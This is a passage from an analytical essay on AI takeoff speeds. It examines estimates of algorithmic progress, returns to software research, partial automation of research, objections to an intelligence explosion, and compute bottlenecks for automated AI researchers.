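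Reasoning models probably explain part of the spread. An Epoch AI analysis estimated that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. A single tenfold gain within a two-year period multiplies the yearly rate by about 3.2, which would turn a 3-fold trend into a nearly 10-fold one. The trend would then fall back unless another gain of that size followed. Estimates that count only training compute also attribute all of the improvement from reasoning to algorithms, although some of it comes from extra inference compute.

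Catch-up progress is faster because the later developer knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to distil a larger model, whose training compute isn't counted in the new model's total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, but its estimate still rises from 6-fold to 9-fold when it tracks the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores.

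The catch-up figure is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model. It is much less useful for predicting how quickly the leading developer can surpass that model, which is what matters for takeoff. A range of 3-fold to 10-fold is more sensible for that purpose, though the evidence for the upper half is weaker because developers have published so little about the compute behind their recent models.

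### Dividing the growth

To turn these rates into shares, we also need the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, it doubles every five and a half months. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, their share of the growth in effective compute is

share = ln(a) / (ln(a) + ln(4.5))

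The calculation uses logarithms because the two factors multiply. For a 3-fold improvement, the share is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.50), or 42%. For a 10-fold improvement, it is 60%.

Part of the growth in training compute came from better chips, which provide about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year at the long-run rate of one doubling every 2.5 years. The remaining 3.4-fold annual growth came from spending more on each run, by using more chips or using them for longer.

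| Yearly algorithmic progress | Share from algorithms | Share from better chips | Share from more chips and longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| 3.5× | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 6× | 54% | 8% | 37% |
| 10× | 60% | 7% | 32% |

Better chips contributed least in every row. Even if performance per dollar rose 49% a year, Epoch AI's faster estimate, chips would account for only 15% of the growth in the first row. Language models improved mainly because developers spent more money and found better methods. A cycle in which faster machines sped up the design of their successors played little part, because the chip industry advanced at its usual pace throughout.

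Tadepalli uses the 3.5-fold estimate in his own model and attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. He gets 40% with the 2024 pretraining estimate and 52% with the capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The three figures are close, but they all assume that better methods help small and large runs equally.

### Methods that work best at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it helped. They undid individual improvements in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

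Most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and some saved almost nothing. They included new ways of representing each word's position in a sentence and new rules for adjusting the parameters during training. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network widely used for language before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

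Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested:

- *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about 2 times as efficient.
- Better datasets give a gain of up to 3-fold.
- Better ways of splitting text into tokens give about 1.6-fold.

This brought the total to 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the *transformer*, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at reaching an easy target to 29 times at a harder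 one.

A little algebra shows why the advantage grows. For each design, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute:

avoidable loss = a / C^b

If b is 0.06 for the LSTM and 0.09 for the transformer, round numbers chosen for illustration, the transformer can match the LSTM's loss while its compute grows only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.06/0.09, or two-thirds. When the LSTM gets 1,000 times as much compute, the transformer needs only 100 times as much to match it. The transformer's advantage has therefore grown tenfold, although its design has not changed.

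Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 compute levels, early transformers were about 77 times as efficient as the models they replaced. At 2023 levels, the estimate is 352 times. They also tested a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017. It was less efficient than the modern one by roughly the same factor at every size, so the gain from those improvements doesn't depend on scale.

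The other scale-dependent change was how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The two methods give similar results at small scales, but at the scale of 2023 the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

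| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything that works equally well at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The scale-independent remainder is a 2.6-fold improvement over eleven years, or only about 1.1-fold a year. If we counted only this remainder as algorithmic progress, algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute would fall from 42% to 6%.

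Developers with small budgets would have gained much less from better algorithms. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period. Moore's law would have provided a 32-fold gain in ten years. Whether software contributed more than hardware therefore depends on how much compute the developer had.

### How far to trust the 88%

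The experiments clearly show that the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but the 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, from runs that start at about 10¹⁶ FLOP on models far smaller than GPT-3 to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total if the assumed difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

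The total is less certain. Tadepalli quotes a 6,930-fold gain from the same research, about twice the figure above, though the scale-independent part is still 2.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues say their total is only 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. But they count from 2012, whereas the 22,000-fold figure starts in 2014. If the compute required halved every 8.4 months, the gain over their eleven years would be about 54,000-fold, so the gap is closer to 16-fold. Improvements they didn't test might explain the gap, or the 2024 estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could overstate the total gain by about a factor of ten, because models with better methods also tended to have more compute.

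The 2024 study estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, about 7-fold. In its equation, transformers reduce the loss by the same percentage at every size, so it could not capture an advantage that grows with compute. The transformer's growing advantage would then look like a steady series of inventions.

This also makes the yearly rate depend on which older method we compare against. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but never changes the design. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison gives a rate of zero. A fast rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers are still improving current ones.

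The 6% figure, by contrast, understates the role of algorithms, because it credits compute with all the gains that also required the transformer. A developer still using LSTMs in 2023 could have made a 352-fold gain by switching to transformers, without buying more chips. The comparison of old and new SAT-solving programs showed a similar pattern, with about half of the improvement requiring both new software and a new computer. There is no natural way to divide such joint gains between algorithms and compute, and the share for algorithms can be anywhere from 6% to about 40% depending on how they are divided.

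### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may account for the largest part of the remainder. AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in an August 2025 blog post that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, this includes better filtering of pretraining text and the large sums developers spend on post-training material.

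The 2024 results are compatible with this view. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, nearly all of the algorithmic contribution came from getting more out of each token rather than each parameter. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether those gains came from better text or from better use of the same text.

Direct comparisons of pretraining datasets partly support Millidge. In a 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Jeffrey Li and colleagues claimed that their new dataset made training 10 times as efficient. Most of the older web datasets they tested were within a factor of 3 of one another. A 3- to 10-fold gain is large compared with the gains from most changes in network design but small compared with the estimated gain from the transformer. Data therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the progress up to 2023. It could explain more of the progress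 since then, as developers have relied more on post-training.

The source of the gains affects how long they can continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text provides a one-time boost, since a developer can remove the worst pages only once. Material for post-training may be easier to keep producing, since AI could help build it. Much of this material consists of *reinforcement learning environments*, practice tasks where a program checks the model's answers. If the researchers are right, an automated research team would spend less time inventing network designs and more time writing and checking tasks. Progress might be quick in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slower where only an experienced person can judge the result.

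### Whether algorithms would improve without more compute

Scale-dependence matters for takeoff because AI can write new software much faster than anyone can build new chips. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple equations for AI capability, C, in terms of algorithms, A, and training compute, T. The usual one is

C = A × T

Under this equation, better algorithms can replace any amount of compute. The other is an extreme case in which they can't:

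C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100 under either equation. Researchers then raise A to 1,000 while compute (T) stays at 10. The usual equation now gives a capability of 10,000. The other still gives 100, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the new algorithms.

Now suppose compute also rises, from 10 to 100. The second equation gives 100 × 100 = 10,000, a hundredfold increase from ten times the compute. The researchers had finished their work before this period began, but an observer who used the first equation would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold during it.

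The historical evidence does not fully support the second equation, under which automated researchers could produce brilliant algorithms and still have to wait for data centres. Gundlach's measurements suggest that a method's advantage rises gradually with compute, with no point at which it stops helping. An invention as important as the transformer could therefore bring a large gain on existing chips.

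Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well on much larger machines, and little reason to spend years getting better results from small ones or to design a system that would need a computer nobody could afford. If compute stopped growing, researchers would probably change their goals, and methods for a fixed amount of compute might improve faster than they have in the past.

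Some evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, far above 1.1-fold, for a fixed level of performance that is now very modest. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers played no part. But training time is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, since faster chips shorten it too. Matching GPT-2 has also become a popular challenge for programmers, who put much more effort into it than into most small models.

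A method that helps mainly in large runs may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers could overlook it, whatever their goals, unless they have enough experimental compute to try it at scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. An automated research team with limited compute would tend to discard those methods.

### What slower compute growth would do

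Whitfill and colleagues assume a close connection between compute and algorithms. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. A simplified version of their reasoning starts with

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

If algorithmic progress is a fixed multiple, m, of the growth in compute, this becomes

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + m) × growth of compute

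The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute growth reduces progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. That is a 39% fall in the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Algorithmic progress would slow from 3.5-fold to about 2.1-fold a year, and the time horizon would double every ten and a half months instead of every six and a half.

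Whitfill and colleagues applied their full model to OpenAI's projection of its future compute. They found that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability (METR usually uses 50%) seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

The projection is a useful warning against extending the trend without asking what sustains it, but it can't settle whether software could drive a takeoff because, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, their model rules out an explosion from software alone by assumption. Their main evidence is that compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will look proportional, whether or not one depends on the other.

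The trend may also not be steady. Tadepalli reports METR figures showing that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. A strictly proportional model can explain that speed-up only if the logarithm of compute grew about one and a half times as fast throughout the later period. Nobody can check this properly, because Cunningham and colleagues found very little data on the training compute of models released since 2024.

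One of the few available comparisons suggests that language models can advance without a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, an improvement that usually took leading models a year.

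OpenAI achieved this largely by putting more of its effort into post-training a model that was probably smaller. It could do so because training for reasoning was new and still offered large gains for little compute. The comparison also overstates the gain from algorithms, because GPT-5 earned its score at a high reasoning setting, which uses far more inference compute than GPT-4.5's immediate answers. Epoch AI expected later models to return to larger training runs as post-training required more compute.

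## When software that improves software would accelerate

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

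Good's conclusion depends on a premise he left out, that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose instead that the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a further 5%, the next machine 2.5%, and so on. Improvement never stops, but no machine in the series is ever more than 22% better than the first.

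The missing premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections are reasonable. Whether the premise holds over many rounds of improvement depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and we can't learn that from one example.

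### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

Bostrom calls this difficulty recalcitrance. In his equation, the pace of a takeoff is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI's optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. For faster growth, recalcitrance has to fall as intelligence rises.

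Bostrom worked through a case in which recalcitrance is 1/I, where I is the AI's intelligence. His calculation starts when the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as its human designers do:

rate of change in I = c × (1 + I) × I

Inside the brackets, 1 is the designers' constant effort and I is the AI's own. The final I comes from dividing by 1/I. Bostrom chose c so that the designers alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months. With the AI helping, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months from the start.

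Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, reasoning that a constant research effort had kept doubling the capacity of computers. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s, and concludes that recalcitrance had been rising. But recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. The twentieth doubling adds more than 500,000 times as much capacity as the first, so even if it takes 18 times the effort, each unit of capacity takes about 1/29,000 as much. For computing capacity, Bostrom's assumption was only slightly too optimistic. Thorstad's better objection is that a computer with a million times as many transistors is not a million times as intelligent.

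In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the important quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

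That pace was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With no delay, Yudkowsky notes, the same k would have doubled the neutron level every tenth of a second. The speed of self-improvement likewise depends on both the return from each design cycle and how long the cycle takes. Cycle length favours software over chips, because software can be redesigned faster.

### The threshold for acceleration

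Economists who study AI research use a measure of these returns that they can try to estimate. The *returns to software research*, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes AI four times as efficient. In symbols, with efficiency A and cumulative research R both starting at 1,

A = R^r

Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If each copy needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the amount of research done per unit of time is proportional to A. With a suitable unit of time,

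dR/dt = A

The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R, which is A/R. Since R equals A^(1/r), this gives

growth rate of A = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than one, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r equals one, growth is exponential, and if r is less than one, growth slows down. The chip series in Yudkowsky's early essay has the same threshold, because progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

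The table shows the results for four values of r. Research needed and time taken are relative to the previous doubling, and the last column assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Research needed for each doubling | Time taken by each doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38× | 1.19× | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89× | 6.3 years |
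| 2 | 1.41× | 0.71× | 3.3 years |

Infinitely many doublings, including the first, would take about 3.4 years when r is 2 and 9.2 years when r is 1.2. As with faster chips, the infinite result only means that the equation must fail at some point.

Progress with r just above one isn't much faster than with r just below one, at least for a while. Ten doublings take 11.8 years with r at 0.95 and 8.7 years with r at 1.05. The starting speed may matter more. If a large number of AI copies cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings would take only about two years even with r at 0.8. AI would then be a thousand times more efficient, though there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense.

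Davidson and Thomas Houlden also assume in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that research labour is proportional to the level of software while compute stays constant. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. One simplification in the derivation above is that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. The usual economic model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, relaxes this with two parameters:

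growth rate of A = δ × (research effort)^λ / A^β

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. A λ below one means researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the threshold is still one, but duplication weakens the acceleration. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling is only 16% shorter than the last, compared with 29% without duplication.

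### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of research staff, so r is 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared efficiency gains in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers, and Davidson and Houlden made an estimate for computer vision. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers.

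| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | Several areas | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

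Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only one range is entirely above it. The ranges are also defined differently. For example, Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, while Tadepalli gives a 95% interval. The estimates aren't independent, because Ho or Davidson worked on every one except the last.

### How wrong inputs change the answer

Estimates of r depend heavily on how researchers measure progress. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, r is about 1.3 if efficiency grew 3-fold a year and 2.7 if it grew 10-fold. But r is only 0.1 if researchers count only the gains that work equally well at any scale, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 1.1-fold a year.

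The right measure for this loop is the computation needed to run a model, since that determines how many copies the chips can support, but most of the data are about training. In image recognition, the two seem to have improved at similar rates. The computation needed to run the best systems fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, according to Forethought, halving about every 15 months. The computation needed to train them halved every 16 months.

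Research effort is at least as hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff at leading AI companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year. Using the sector-wide figure would raise his r from 1.07 to 4.4, while counting experimental compute as part of research effort would lower it from 1.07 to 0.8.

Ho and Whitfill's own figures show a similar gap. When they measure research by counting papers, they get an r of 1.89 for language models. They also tried combining OpenAI's compute spending, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, with its staff numbers, which grew 2.3-fold, giving compute two-thirds of the weight. Compared with their estimate of efficiency growth, this combined measure implies an r of about 0.96. Whether r for the same technology is above or below the threshold therefore depends on how research is measured.

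Neither method accounts well for ideas from outside the group it counts. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, but a count of language-model papers omits the computer vision research that largely produced them. A count of OpenAI's staff omits university researchers. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r, though they accept that academic ideas may be less useful for the largest models.

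Davidson has pointed out biases in the other direction. Researchers' computing power grew during the years covered by the data, so some of the progress credited to them came from extra experiments. Each increase in the size of training runs also made new easy improvements available, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms at that scale. With a fixed stock of chips, these new easy improvements would stop appearing. For a takeoff driven by software alone, these corrections seem more important than the correction for missing academics, because computing power would no longer be growing.

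Errors could also come from the model itself. Ho and Whitfill note that economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An explosion could increase research effort by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so in the model, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately.

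### Research that is only partly automated

The derivation above assumes that AI already does all the research. While people still do some of it, the gains from AI depend on how much the remaining human work slows the rest. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and tracks two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

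If only efficiency improves, automated tasks become almost free, but people still have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

human-only output / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The other symbol, σ, is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, it can't make up for it at all. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is then ten times the human-only output. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 from GATE, an economic model of automation, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Nobody has measured σ directly for AI research, and this example shows how much it matters.

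If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour must be spread across more and more tasks. AI could then do nearly every job in a laboratory, but there might be too few copies to do them all quickly. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires growth in both capability and the amount of AI labour, and the slower of the two eventually limits the speed.

He measures each as a return, in the same way as r. The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. The capability return is the number of times the limit in the formula doubles when cumulative research doubles. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he estimates it from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then looks at how long METR's test tasks took people, and finds that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60%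 of the remaining human work. His calculation is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

In the numerator, 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rare, 0.46 is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, and 1.93 is the horizon's yearly growth. In the denominator, 0.61 is σ and 0.86 is the yearly growth of research staff. Both growth rates are logarithmic. Before rounding, the capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

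The evidence for a capability return of 3.45 is weaker than its distance from one suggests. The 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour lowers it to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead also gives a return of about 1.4, and making both changes gives roughly 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. If AI improves at messy work more slowly than its time horizon grows, the calculation overstates how quickly people's share of research is shrinking.

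To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values from the ranges he considered plausible.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one | 49% |
| Only capability above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose and on data from a period when compute and research staff were both growing. Choosing different evidence would easily change it. His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which, the scale-independent gains of 1.1-fold a year, gets a sixth of the weight. Leaving out that estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

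Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The model leaves out two possibilities that would favour an explosion. In it, AI can never automate all of the research, however advanced it becomes, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient researcher.

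### Whether high returns would last

Even if r is above one today, it could fall later. Thorstad gives an example from population forecasts. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if this kind of growth continued. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad's most general reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that this would affect artificial researchers too, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the people working on it.

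But r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. At r = 1.2, every doubling takes 78% more research than the last, yet progress still accelerates. The chip industry, Thorstad's main example from computing, has an r of about 5, because capacity doubled many times while research effort grew 18-fold. His objection holds only if r falls substantially as research continues. The drug figures suggest this is possible, and the available AI data can't rule it out.

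Thorstad mentions that circuits overheat and that transistors are only about ten atoms wide, but these physical limits are a weaker objection here because better software can run on existing chips. Software has its own limit, however, because for any task and machine some program is the most efficient, and researchers may already be close to that limit. Suppose r stayed at 1.2 for five doublings and then fell below one. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about seven and a half months, and later ones would take longer and longer. After those five doublings, AI would be 32 times as efficient, a large improvement but not an intelligence explosion.

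Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. Speeding up nine-tenths of the work can make the whole at most ten times as fast, just as when adding processors to a computer. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limit when α is 0.9 and σ is zero. The limit rises if AI takes over part of the remaining tenth, so one slow step doesn't necessarily stop the acceleration. A step that AI can't speed up at all would stop it. Running experiments could be such a step if compute is scarce, a possibility that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers.

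His next objection resembles Felten's argument from chess. Exponential growth in computing power has also produced only linear gains in performance in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This affects whether the acceleration would lead to far-superhuman AI, but not whether software research would accelerate, because r measures the computation needed for a fixed ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain in efficiency, or about 20 doublings, might provide if the AIs started out as good as the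 best human experts. There might be 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also be ahead of the best expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

If that is roughly right, 20 doublings, or about a millionfold gain, would produce an enormous workforce of what Chalmers calls AI+. But three times the gap between two human experts is much smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse, which was his standard for AI++. Reaching AI++ might therefore require software gains well beyond a millionfold, or methods that improve ability more directly.

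Thorstad's remaining objection is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means initially improbable, so the strength of this objection depends on how convincing his others are. The estimates of r aren't strong evidence for growth through many orders of magnitude, but they are too close to one to justify dismissing the idea. The claim that a shorter acceleration will occur needs much less evidence.

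### Many small innovations or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought progress in AI, as in most technologies, came from a large number of small improvements by many people. Ideas also spread between companies as employees change jobs and publish their work. A single AI that improved itself would therefore contribute only a little, and would have trouble getting far ahead of everyone else.

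Yudkowsky later described a position he associated with Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this position, the world economy's roughly exponential growth over decades suggests a return on reinvestment only slightly above one, and AI would gradually take over more of the work and increase the growth rate. Hanson predicted that the economy might then double in a month to a year, so his view still allows for very fast change.

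Yudkowsky replied that the economic record doesn't include the most important kind of reinvestment. Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but people couldn't use the proceeds to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could make changes like these to itself. He also argued that evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence may not become exponentially harder.

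The first point is a good reason not to extend economic growth rates to AI. The evolutionary argument is much weaker, and Yudkowsky called his short version oversimplified. Evolution enlarged human brains as well as reorganising them, so the comparison provides little evidence about what better software could do on the same hardware. Natural selection may also find some improvements easy that engineers find hard, and others hard that engineers find easy.

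The history of AI partly supports each of them. Most of the algorithmic gains that Grace studied came in small steps, as Hanson expected. The transformer was a much larger step. Google's researchers invented it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and many other developers soon used it, so a large innovation doesn't necessarily give one company a lasting lead.

An explosion doesn't need large innovations. Forethought's argument relies on ordinary, gradual improvements, and the equation for r contains no sudden jumps. If r is above one, thousands of small improvements can accelerate progress as much as a few big ones. Hanson's view of innovation is therefore a better argument against a single project taking over than against a fast takeoff. One project's lead would also depend on secrecy, since an AI company whose research staff are copies of its own model has no researchers who can take their ideas to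 a competitor.

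## Whether automated research would run short of computing power

The condition that r must exceed one assumes that research depends only on researchers, but AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new network design or training method will help, so researchers train one model with it and one without it and compare them. If each model takes 1% of the compute of a full-size training run, fifty comparisons use as much compute as the full-size run.

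Smaller experiments use less compute, but Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If this is generally true, a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them quickly.

### How developers divide their compute

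Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024, based on press reports about documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running its models. About $500 million, or 10% of the R&D total, went to the final training runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The reports spread part of the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The share would be about 12% if OpenAI had spent only the reported amount.

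Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether other companies followed the same pattern. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their compute spending so they could sell shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
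| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Besides experiments, the rest of the money paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. The table is also in dollars, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or prepare the next run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

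These figures suggest that a developer couldn't free much compute for experiments by giving up its other activities. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and stopped serving customers, its budget for other research would have grown about 1.5-fold, from $4.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Automated researchers would also need some of that compute to run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, assigns 5% to 10% of the leading company's compute to running the AI researchers and 35% to their experiments.

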